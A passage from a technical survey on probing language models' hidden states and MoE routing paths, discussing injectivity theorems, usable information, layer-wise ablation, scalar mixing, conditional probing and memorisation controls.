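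For models that process text from left to right, the assumption is now a theorem. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost surely give different hidden states at their last token. The proof has three steps:

1. The distance between the two hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values so thin that it has no volume.
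2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that keep the two texts apart. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore avoid the thin set with probability one.
3. Training steps can stretch and bend the space of parameters but cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't lead into the thin set either.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) had already proved a version for untrained transformers, covering the hidden states of all tokens at each layer. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer of any model they tested. Their algorithm recovers the text from the hidden states of one layer. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state. On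 GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average.

The theorem does not cover the rounding that computers do. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions, but the closest pairs of texts moved closer together with long contexts and aggressive rounding of the model's weights. In contrast, Nikolaou and colleagues found that rounding weights to 4 or 8 bits more than doubled the smallest distances.

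From the first layer onwards, a token's hidden state determines the whole text up to that token. The embedding doesn't, because it reflects only the token and its position. Every layer from the first onwards therefore has the same Shannon information about the tag $Y$, and so does every prefix or suffix of these layers. If a researcher splits them into early layers $E$ and late layers $L$, $I(Y;E \mid L)$ and $I(Y;L \mid E)$ are both zero wherever the cut is made. A probe on hidden states that does worse without some layers has failed to extract information that the remaining layers still contain. Nikolaou and colleagues draw the same conclusion about failed probes in general.

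Published estimates of mutual information by layer need the same caution. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) trained GPT-2 Small on an arithmetic task and used a formula based on distances between hidden states to estimate how much information each layer holds about the correct next token. The estimate fell from 0.272 at layer 10 to 0.019 at layer 12, while the accuracy of answers taken from the hidden state rose from 55 to 72 percent. A state that yields the right answer 72 percent of the time must hold more than a little information about it. The formula evidently responds to how the hidden states are arranged in space, which may be useful to know but is not Shannon information.

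This argument doesn't apply to routing paths, because a router's choice of experts discards almost everything about its input. Two texts can easily produce the same choices in a layer, so early and late parts of a path can differ in Shannon information. Researchers can't measure that difference by counting how often each half-path occurs with each tag, because half of a Mixtral path has about $10^{23}$ possible values and Antoine and colleagues had roughly 77,600 training tokens. Researchers need a probe that generalizes to new paths, so the result again depends on what the probe can learn.

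### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues built this dependence into the definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They begin with an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computation could break the code, so for that observer the message is as informative about the sender's plans as the plain text. For anyone else, it is useless until someone decrypts it. Decryption therefore creates information that people can use, which Shannon's theory doesn't allow for.

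Their measure starts from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ takes a signal $x$ and assigns a probability $f[x](y)$ to every label $y$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve, and usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in it:

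$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest expected loss that the family can achieve without any input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's. Xu and colleagues require that the family can always ignore its input, as a probe can by setting weights to zero. Extra input therefore can't raise the lowest achievable loss, so usable information is never negative.

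Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to several inputs. The conditional usable information in $E$, beyond what the family can already extract from $L$, is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E \to Y \mid L) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid L) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid E, L)$$

Input ablation estimates this if the researcher measures the probe's cross-entropy (the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct tag) instead of its accuracy. The earlier equation also holds here, because $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid E, L)$ cancels just as the full-input accuracy did. Using this measure, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information beyond the word's identity lasts into deeper layers than ordinary probes had suggested.

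Unlike Shannon information, usable information can differ between two layers even when each determines the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a signal that encodes a label very nonlinearly can contain much information about it, little of which is usable. Which layer has more usable information therefore depends on the probe family as well as the layers, and a different family can reverse the result.

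Suppose the early part consists of two independent fair coin tosses, and the label is their exclusive-or. The late part is a single bit that equals the label 90% of the time, as if the model had computed the label in between with occasional errors. A linear probe can't compute exclusive-or, so if it is trained as usual to minimise cross-entropy, its best prediction from the early part is always 50% for each label. A multilayer probe can learn exclusive-or perfectly.

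| Probe | Early part alone | Late part alone | Both | Drop without early part | Drop without late part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Multilayer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

A researcher using the linear probe would conclude that the late part matters more, while one using the multilayer probe on the same signals would conclude that the early part does. Both results are correct, because the linear probe measures how directly the label can be read off and the multilayer probe measures whether it can be worked out at all.

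Antoine and colleagues' conclusion about early and late layers also depends on their classifier. The classifier apparently treats expert numbers as quantities, so renumbering the experts in one layer could increase or decrease the information it can use, even though the Shannon information of the paths would stay the same.

### Whether to restrict the probe

If the choice of probe can reverse the result, it is tempting to avoid choosing and simply use the best probe available, as Pimentel and colleagues recommended in 2020. Their reason is that they see probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. The cross-entropy of any probe $q$ is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so each probe gives a lower bound:

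$$I(Y;X) \geq H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid X)$$

The better the probe, the closer the bound is to the truth, so deliberately using a weak probe only makes the estimate worse. On this account, learning the task is the same as revealing what the hidden states encode, so there is no reason to worry that a powerful probe might do the first instead of the second.

They concluded that, because hidden states contain exactly the information in the sentence, researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the model. They acknowledged that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, but said that ease of extraction still needed a rigorous definition. They added that Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared the same year, may have provided one.

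Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude instead that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. A table that gave every sentence its own serial number would have as much Shannon information about grammar as BERT, but no one would say the table had learned any grammar. BERT usefully makes grammatical properties accessible, much as decryption makes a message readable, and mutual information doesn't measure this. Hewitt and colleagues regard the probe family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. A linear family, for example, is the hypothesis that a weighted sum is enough to find the property. They don't name a correct family, and recommend choosing one for reasons outside the theory.

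Hewitt and colleagues have the stronger argument about which layers hold information. Given hidden states, the ideal probe that Pimentel and colleagues aim for would show no drop in accuracy when early or late layers are removed, whatever the model or property. Asking where information is located is therefore meaningful only for a limited observer. Papers still describe such measures differently, though. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats a linear probe's performance at each layer as an approximation to mutual information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which tests how well restricted decoders can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, describes its measure as closer to $\mathcal{V}$-information.

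Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revise their earlier position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They agree that Shannon information gives unhelpful answers about probing, but they find it arbitrary to restrict probes to a particular family, such as linear probes. Instead, they limit the amount of training data and measure how much a probe can extract after seeing a given number of examples. With unlimited data, their measure approaches Shannon information if the probe's family includes the true relationship, and $\mathcal{V}$-information if it doesn't.

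With little data, the measure can be negative. When the task was to label grammatical relations between words, probes trained on very few examples did worse with hidden states from BERT-like models than with no input, because they overfitted the many dimensions. Pimentel and colleagues saw a milder form of this in 2020. Their probes extracted 0.06 bits less about Basque tags from BERT's hidden states than from fastText vectors, which represent words without context, although the true difference can't be negative.

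The same effect can occur in input ablation. The full input has more numbers than any shortened one, so a probe may overfit it more, and removing a few layers could even raise accuracy. Overfitting would distort both drops in accuracy, but the distortion would largely cancel in the comparison of prefix and suffix, since those two inputs are the same size.

### What "in the early layers" can mean

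In the invented figures for dbrx, the probe's accuracy is 0.86 with the full path, 0.84 with the prefix and 0.78 with the suffix. If these figures were real, we could say that the prefix is nearly sufficient for this probe, which loses only two points without the late layers. We could also say that the early layers supply something this probe can't get from the others, because accuracy falls eight points when they are removed.

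These results would not justify saying that the information is only in the early layers, because the suffix still scores 60 points above a constant guess. That claim would require the prefix to score about as well as the full input and the suffix to score about as badly as a probe with no input. Even then, the claim would hold only for the chosen family of probes, and with hidden states it could never mean that the late layers had lost the information altogether.

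A probe's score does not show which layer computed the information, because late hidden states and late expert choices can both depend on what an early layer computed. In an input ablation, saying that a tag is "in" a layer can only mean that a probe can read the tag there.

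## Classifiers given growing or paired sets of layers

Researchers were varying the layers given to a probe several years before Antoine and colleagues worked on routing paths. They studied dense models, which have no separate experts, and gave the probe hidden states instead of expert choices. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns BERT and its relatives, which are small by current standards, so its numbers are outdated, but its designs are still in use. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) trains probes on single layers and on a weighted mixture of all layers in Llama 3 models, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares layers in newer models on a general benchmark for text representations.

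### Adding one layer at a time

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for eight kinds of linguistic information in BERT, from POS tags to coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing). They froze BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers) and trained probes for each task. For POS tagging, the probe received only the vectors of the token it had to tag, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

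Concatenating 25 hidden states would have made a very large input. Tenney and colleagues instead used scalar mixing, which blends a token's hidden states into one vector of the usual size:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{n} s_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

The probe learns the numbers $a_0, \dots, a_n$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ along with its own weights. The softmax makes the mixing weights $s_\ell$ positive and makes them add up to 1. Tenney and colleagues took a high weight as evidence that a layer has more information about the task, and summarised the weights by their centre of gravity, which is an average layer number:

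$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{n} \ell\, s_\ell$$

Their second measure, cumulative scoring, is an input ablation. They trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the whole model. Each probe mixed the layers it had, so its size hardly changed as the input grew. If $A_\ell$ is the test score of the probe on layers 0 to $\ell$, the differential score of layer $\ell$ is the improvement that it brings, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by those improvements:

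$$\Delta_\ell = A_\ell - A_{\ell-1}, \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \Delta_\ell}$$

For example, suppose a model with three layers gives cumulative scores of 89, 94, 96 and 97 for layers 0 to 3. The differential scores are 5, 2 and 1, and the expected layer is (5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 8 = 1.5. The sums start at layer 1, so they leave out the 89 points from the embedding. The expected layer therefore describes only the examples that a probe gets wrong without context but right when given more layers.

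Very few such examples exist for POS tags. With layer 0 alone, the probe got 89 percent of the tags right on OntoNotes, so the later layers together could add at most 11 percentage points. The most-common-tag program scored close to that, with 91 percent on Antoine and colleagues' sample of the same corpus.

For many of the eight tasks, the largest differential scores in BERT-large fell in layers 1 to 7. The mixing weights were highest in layers 9 to 20, well after most of the gains. On both measures, POS tags came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order. The paper's title refers to older language-processing systems, which ran separate programs for these tasks in much the same order.

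### Why the mixing weights peak later than the gains

A differential score compares a probe that has layers 0 to $\ell$ with one that has only layers 0 to $\ell-1$, so once the early layers are enough for most examples, no later layer can add much. The mixing weights instead come from a single probe that has every layer and can give more weight to whichever layer is easiest to use.

Suppose prefixes ending at layers 0, 3, 7 and 15 score 89, 95, 97 and 97.5 percent. Layers 1 to 7 add 8 of the 8.5 points gained. But a probe that has to blend all its layers into one vector may still give layer 15 the most weight if the tags are slightly easier to read there, even though layer 3 would be enough for most tokens. Tenney and colleagues similarly suggested that a probe can guess many examples from shallow statistics in early layers, while hard examples may need much later layers. They found the highest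 weights on or just after the last layers that still improved the score, particularly when the weights were concentrated in a few layers.

The residual stream gives another reason, which follows from the formula for the mixture. Let $d^{(j)} = h^{(j)} - h^{(j-1)}$ be the change that layer $j$ makes to a token's hidden state. Since the mixing weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{n} s_\ell\, h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\, d^{(j)}, \qquad c_j = \sum_{\ell=j}^{n} s_\ell$$

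The change that layer $j$ makes therefore counts with the combined weight of layer $j$ and every layer after it. If a probe put half its weight on layer 10 of BERT-large and half on layer 14, its centre of gravity would be 12. But the changes from layers 1 to 10 would enter the mixture at full strength, those from layers 11 to 14 at half strength, and those from layers 15 to 24 not at all. A probe can thus have late mixing weights and still rely mainly on what early layers computed. (In BERT, each change includes a rescaling of the whole vector, so a later layer can also shrink what an earlier one added.)

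Mixing weights also depend on how long the vectors are. If the vectors of layer 0 are a tenth as long as those of layer 5, layer 0 needs ten times the weight to contribute equally to the mixture. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) measured vector lengths for 500 tokens and found that the embeddings of XLNet, a relative of BERT, are far shorter than its later hidden states. Other researchers had concluded from a high weight on layer 0 that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings in a coreference task. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, the weight was high only because the embeddings are short.

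BERT's vectors have roughly the same length in every layer, so this problem is less serious for Tenney and colleagues' results. Still, Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could matter. They recommend rescaling the vectors before mixing them, or training a separate probe on each layer so that no mixing weights are needed.

Cumulative scores are safer in this respect because they measure performance on held-out examples. But mixing layers restricts the probe, because it applies the same weights for "noun" and "verb" to the blended vector, whichever layers went into it. If layer 3 encodes the difference along one direction and layer 9 along another, the probe can't apply different weights to each layer, as it could if it received them side by side. Tenney and colleagues even saw some scores fall when they added the last one or two layers, which they attributed to overfitting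 on distracting features.

### An order that holds only on average

A task's average position in the layers is a poor guide to how BERT handles a particular word. Tenney and colleagues traced the probes' predictions through BERT-base for sentences with ambiguous words, including one that begins *china today blacked out a cnn interview*. The text is in lower case, and *china today* is the name of a television network. At first, the probes labelled *today* as a common noun and a date. In later layers, they relabelled it as part of a proper noun and *china today* as an organisation, and then changed the semantic role of *china today* to the agent of *blacked out*. Tenney and colleagues concluded that high-level information can help determine low-level properties such as a word's part of speech, the reverse of the average order.

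Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, also objected to the average order. They re-examined this study and a similar one, and judged the evidence for a pipeline-like separation of knowledge by layer inconclusive. Using their own probe, GridLoc, which also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found stronger regularities than those that depend on depth. They questioned whether layer depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

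The objection weakens the order of the eight tasks more than the result for POS tags. A probe gets most tags right from the embedding, and this result does not depend on any comparison with semantic roles or coreference. But if changing the random seed can move a task's centre of gravity by a layer or two, small differences between tasks are not evidence that BERT processes one kind of information before another.

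### What early and late layers get wrong in Dutch

Accuracy on all tokens can hide different strengths in different layers, as the earlier invented figures for dbrx illustrated. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) provide a real example from Dutch in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* They probed two 12-layer models: BERTje, trained only on Dutch text, and multilingual BERT, trained on text in 104 languages. For every layer, they trained one probe on that layer alone and another on a mixture of it and all the layers before it. They used two collections of tagged text, one from Wikipedia and one from newspapers, with 16 POS tags.

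The cumulative results resembled those for English. Accuracy rose as the classifiers received more of the early layers and stopped rising towards the last ones. For POS tags, the mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9, earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. The weight curves were nearly the same for both text collections.

Probes on single layers sometimes scored lower at one layer than at the layer before it, even though adding that layer to the mixture raised the cumulative score. Such a layer supplies new information while making other information harder to extract. De Vries and colleagues suggested that the model discards some information to make room for other information. If so, the kinds of error should change with depth even where overall accuracy does not.

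To check this, they compared the predictions of all 26 single-layer probes, 13 for each model, on the Wikipedia text. For 85 percent of the test tokens, every probe was right. The remaining 1,720 tokens, which at least one probe had tagged wrongly, showed clear differences between categories:

| Category | Change with depth |
|---|---|
| Closed categories, such as determiners and pronouns | Scores rose over about the first six layers, then mostly stayed level |
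| Nouns and proper nouns | Scores rose quickly and stayed fairly stable, with some decline in BERTje |
| Verbs | Scores went on rising for longer than those of nouns |
| Adjectives and adverbs | Scores declined in the later layers |

The types of errors also changed. Probes on the first half of the layers more often mistook verbs and adverbs for determiners, while probes on the second half more often mistook nouns and proper nouns for adjectives. For some words, the predicted tag switched back and forth between layers. *Maar*, for example, can be a conjunction ("but") or an adverb. In one sentence where it was a conjunction, BERTje's probes tagged it as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 and correctly at the other layers.

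A probe on BERTje might therefore do worse on verbs without the late layers and worse on adjectives without the early ones. A single accuracy curve averages these effects, weighted by how common each category is and how often probes get it wrong. Antoine and colleagues report accuracy by category for complete paths but only overall accuracy for shortened ones, so their curves could hide similar differences.

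De Vries and colleagues advised anyone using BERT's hidden states in another program to combine several layers instead of choosing the single best one. They based this advice on how the errors were distributed, but other researchers have compared single layers with combinations directly.

### All layers together against each one alone

In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in translation systems with up to four layers. The systems were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Each layer receives the output of the layer below, but unlike transformers, these systems have no running sum that automatically carries early layers' contributions upwards.

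Belinkov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict full morphological tags, which specify features such as case, number and tense as well as the part of speech. In models for five language pairs, layer 1 was the best single layer, and accuracy mostly fell with each layer above it. Layer 1 was also the best single layer for POS tagging. But a probe on the concatenated states of all four layers did significantly better than one on layer 1. For grammatical dependencies, the best single layer was usually a higher one, and the combination again did better in most cases.

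Layer 1 therefore did not contain everything that a linear probe could use, even for the task at which it was best. But the combined probe was also larger. It took 4,000 numbers from the encoder, against 1,000 for a single-layer probe, and had four times as many weights. The improvement could come from information found only in other layers, from several noisy versions of the same information, or from the probe's larger size. A probe on layers 2 to 4 alone would help show how much layer 1 contributes to the combination, but the main experiment did not include one.

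In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023), the best single layers were at the other end of the network. The study covers 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, a probe predicts the case, gender, number or tense of one word in a sentence, such as whether *read* is past or present in *I read your letter yesterday*. The models, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, each have 12 layers, and the probe's standard input was a mixture of the embedding and the 12 hidden states.

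The mixture's accuracy, averaged over all tasks, was 90.4 percent for multilingual BERT and 91.8 percent for XLM-RoBERTa. Probes on the embedding alone scored about ten points lower, at 80 and 82.2 percent, and the lowest layers did little better. The gap narrowed with depth until the upper layers alone came close to the mixture. Concatenating all 13 vectors gave slightly better results than mixing them, but the probe had roughly ten times as many parameters. The mixture adds only 13 parameters, so probe size can't explain why it outperformed the lower layers.

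These tasks depend more on context than ordinary POS tagging does. Acs and colleagues also ensured that no target word appeared in both the training and test examples, so a probe could not succeed by memorising each word's usual label. Both choices reduce the advantage early layers get from identifying words clearly, and may partly explain why the upper layers did so well. Differences between models could also contribute.

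### Pairing each layer with the embedding

Hewitt and colleagues instead accounted for word identity by giving it to the probe. Their method, conditional probing, compares two probes of the same size. One receives the embedding $B$ and a token's hidden state $h$, written $[B; h]$, and the other receives $[B; 0]$, with zeros in place of the hidden state.

The more common practice, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, subtracts the score of a probe on $B$ alone from that of a probe on $h$ alone. In terms of the remaining uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ defined earlier, the two measures are

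$$\text{baselined} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h), \qquad \text{conditional} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

and subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{conditional} - \text{baselined} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y \mid h)$$

This difference is the drop from removing the embedding while the probe keeps the hidden state, and the conditional measure is the drop from removing the hidden state while the probe keeps the embedding. The two published measures are therefore enough to calculate both drops in a small input ablation, where the embedding is the early part and one later layer is the late part.

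Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, a model from 2018 with an embedding layer and two LSTM layers. They used linear probes and English text from OntoNotes, with 17 POS tags. In bits, their results and the differences between them are:

| Property | Layer paired with the embedding | Baselined | Conditional (loss without the layer) | Difference (loss without the embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
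| POS tag | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| POS tag | 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

On the baselined measure, layer 2 has 0.04 bits less information about POS tags than layer 1, but only 0.02 bits less when the probe also has the embedding. So about half of the apparent decline was information about the word, which the embedding can supply. This fraction is approximate because the figures are rounded to two decimals. The −0.01 for sentiment also reflects rounding and imperfect training, since the true value can't be negative.

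In each pair, removing the later layer hurts the probe far more than removing the embedding. For POS tags, removing layer 2 loses 0.20 bits, while removing the embedding loses 0.04. The hidden state retains most of what a linear probe could get from the embedding and adds information from context. An experimenter who compared only these two sources would conclude that the later layer matters more, even though the embedding alone is enough to tag most tokens correctly.

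The distinction appeared over a greater depth in RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Part-of-speech information declined in the later layers on the baselined measure, but the conditional measure showed that only the information already available in the embedding declined. Conditioning on the embedding reduced the differences between layers for grammatical dependencies. It did not change the results for named entities or sentiment, which depend less on a word's usual part of speech.

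The same kind of loss could explain why early routers predicted tags better than late ones in three of Antoine and colleagues' models, since the classifier received only the path and not the word.

### Comparing each layer with the one before it

Hewitt and colleagues always used the embedding as the baseline. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) used the previous layer instead, because they wanted to know where information first becomes available to a probe rather than where a probe can extract the most. They point out that in a human-designed language-processing system, one would place the tagger at the step that adds the tags, even if later steps keep using them.

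If $A(\ell)$ is now the accuracy of a probe on layer $\ell$ alone and $A(\ell, \ell-1)$ its accuracy on that layer and the previous one together, the local conditional gain and the layer's share of all such gains are

$$g_\ell = A(\ell, \ell-1) - A(\ell-1), \qquad \mathrm{share}_\ell = \frac{\max(0, g_\ell)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max(0, g_j)}$$

Kunz and Kuhlmann calculated these gains for seven 12-layer BERT models, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. The probes had one hidden layer of 64 units and were trained on data from 1,000 sentences per language. Each accuracy was the mean of ten runs with different random seeds.

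They divided the POS test tokens into those that have their word's most common tag and those that have another tag. For a word such as *book*, which is usually a noun, the verb in *book that flight* belongs to the second group. Hewitt and colleagues' results had suggested that such cases would depend on deeper layers. Whether they did depended on the baseline:

| Measure | Average peak layer, most common tag | Average peak layer, other tags |
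|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one layer, compared with the embedding alone | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Accuracy of one layer paired with the embedding | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Gain of one layer over the previous layer | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Probes on single layers predicted the less common tags best at about layer 6, but the largest improvement usually came at layer 1 or 2. On average, the first three layers accounted for 75.7 percent of the local gains on most-common tags and 76.5 percent on the others. Layer 1 alone accounted for 23.5 and 35.4 percent, respectively. Attention first brings in information from other words at layer 1, and Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most helpful features for these probes must be fairly shallow.

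"Three quarters of the gain" means three quarters of the sum of the positive gains. This sum excludes what a probe could already predict from the embedding, and it can be larger than the net improvement. Suppose probes on layers 0 to 3 score 90, 94, 92 and 94 percent, and a probe on each adjacent pair scores the same as the better layer in that pair. The positive gains are 4 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 3, so layer 3 accounts for a third of the total. But it has only restored what layer 2 made harder to read, and accuracy is no higher than after layer 1. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that information can bypass a layer through the residual stream and reappear in this way, and that their measure does not subtract losses.

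The averages also combine very different results from individual models. For the most common tags, the first three layers accounted for 97 percent of the gains in the Hebrew model but 47 percent in the German one. For the other tags, the share ranged from 90 percent in Hebrew to 52 percent in Turkish. Which group of tags came earlier also varied among the seven models, whether the comparison used layer 1, the first two layers or the first three. These differences may not be due to the languages, because the models also differed in their training text and some details of training.

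Results were more consistent for a second pair of tasks, in which the probes had to locate either the word on which another word depends grammatically (its parent) or the parent's own parent (its grandparent). The first three layers accounted for 67 percent of the gains for parents and 61 percent for grandparents, which fits the expectation that finding grandparents requires deeper layers. However, Hebrew showed the opposite pattern, as did Czech by a small margin.

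Some results are also hard to reconcile with Hewitt and colleagues' account of what decays. In five of the seven models, including the English one, accuracy fell more steeply in the later layers on the less common tags than on the most common tags, even when the probe had the embedding. If only information about the word decayed, one might expect accuracy to fall less on those difficult cases.

The two studies used different models, probes and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Hewitt and colleagues measured information in bits over all tokens, most of which have their word's usual tag. Context can make a probe more confident that *book* is a noun, which counts as information beyond the word itself but doesn't change the probe's answer. A late layer could retain much of this information while losing some of what a probe needs to recognise the rarer verb. Testing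 tokens with usual and rarer tags on the same model, using both measures, would show whether this explanation is right.

### The missing suffixes

The cumulative probes that Tenney and colleagues and de Vries and colleagues trained trace one of Antoine and colleagues' two curves. Starting from the full model and going backwards through their scores is the same as removing layers from the end, and the cost of removing the last $k$ of $n$ layers is the sum of those layers' differential scores:

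$$D_{\text{last}} = A_n - A_{n-k} = \sum_{\ell=n-k+1}^{n} \Delta_\ell$$

If nearly all the gains come in the first seven layers, removing the last ten will reduce performance very little. Measuring the effect of removing early layers requires probes on suffixes, such as layers 11 to 24 with the embedding and layers 1 to 10 removed. Neither study trained a series of such probes. Their results show that early layers are enough for most examples, but not whether late layers would have been enough too.

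The order in which layers are added also affects how much credit each one gets. Suppose all 12 layers of a model encode the tag equally well and in the same form. The layer added first then gets all the credit, whether the researcher starts from the first layer of the model or the last. Kunz and Kuhlmann's measure also goes through the layers in order, from each one to the next, and they suggest applying it in reverse to capture information that later layers lose.

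Single-layer results can partly substitute for missing suffix results. A suffix that includes layer 10 should score about as well as layer 10 alone or better, since a probe can learn to ignore the other layers, although overfitting may lower its score slightly. In Acs and colleagues' study, single upper layers scored close to the mixture of all layers, so removing the embedding and the lower hidden states would have lowered the score only slightly. A probe that kept only the embedding or one of the lowest layers scored about ten points lower. For these tasks, late layers were therefore more useful than early ones, the opposite of what Antoine and colleagues found in three of their six models.

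That reversal is to be expected, because late hidden states retain much more of what the early layers computed than late expert choices do. The tasks also differed, and Acs and colleagues tested the probe only on words absent from its training data. The comparison is therefore not evidence against the routing result, but it rules out extending that result to hidden states.

Averaging over all possible orders would make the result independent of where a researcher starts. Shapley values, from game theory, divide credit in this way. Acs and colleagues used them to divide credit among nine positions in and around the target word, but not among layers. For 12 layers and an embedding, the exact calculation would require 2¹³ = 8,192 different inputs for each task, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible with small probes on a small model.

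A less demanding experiment would combine conditional probing with removal from both ends. A researcher could give one probe the token's embedding and the first half of its routing path, and another probe the embedding and the second half. Since both probes would have the word, any difference between their scores would reflect what each half of the path adds. If the first half still scored higher in dbrx-base, deepseek-moe and Phi-3.5-MoE, clearer information about word identity in the early expert choices would not fully explain the advantage.

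## How the probe and the test data shape the drop

Two researchers can remove the same layers of the same model from a probe's input and measure different drops, because the drop also depends on the words in the test data, how the probe is designed and trained, and how much room for improvement the task leaves.

### Words that the probe has already seen

A probe trained on thousands of examples of *the*, all labelled as determiners, can tag the word in the test data without any information about grammar. It only has to recognise the word, because its weights already link the word to the tag. Words that appear in both the training and test data therefore favour the layers that best preserve word identity, which were the early ones in Li and Subramani's comparison of 25 models.

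Almost all the words in standard test data also appear in the training data. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) counted how many test items a program could label from its memory of the training items, and found 98 percent for POS tags in OntoNotes. The count probably includes every word that occurred in training with the right tag, even if it also occurred with others. They say the program used only words with a single tag in training, but English has too many ambiguous words for that to produce such a high figure.

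They then tested linear probes on only the remaining 2 percent, about 4,100 tokens. With BERT's last layer, accuracy fell from about 97 to 82 percent. With a copy of BERT that had random weights, it fell from about 62 to 17 percent, so most of that probe's correct answers had come from memorization. Antoine and colleagues assigned individual tokens to training or test, so their classifiers could also have memorized answers.

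A stricter split, used by Acs and colleagues, puts all occurrences of a word form in either the training data or the test data. This works well for nouns and verbs but less well for small categories such as determiners. If *the* is a test word, the probe has to tag it from its resemblance to *a* and *this*, and *the* is so common that it alone can shift overall accuracy by several points. Researchers can limit the problem by repeating the split with different words and reporting each category separately.

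Another control keeps the repeated words but tests the probe on tokens for which memorizing each word's usual tag gives the wrong answer. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes on each layer of BERT Base with 1,000 English sentences and tested them on tokens that did not have their word's most common tag, such as the verb in *book that flight*. Accuracy was very low in the first layers and much higher in later ones. Depending on the layer, it was 11 to 35 points below accuracy on all test tokens. The gap grew to between 23 and 42 points when the training data also excluded such tokens. Halving the training data at random lowered accuracy by at most one point, so the smaller training set explains little of the increase.

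Early layers can therefore do better on a whole test set even when late layers do better on the tokens whose tag depends on context. Those tokens are a small minority, so they would hardly affect an overall accuracy curve.

### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure memorisation itself. For POS tags, it has three steps:

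1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word, keeping the tags about as frequent as in the real data. *Book* might become a preposition.
2. Relabel the corpus so that each word has its random tag everywhere, whatever the context.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels. Its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones is its selectivity.

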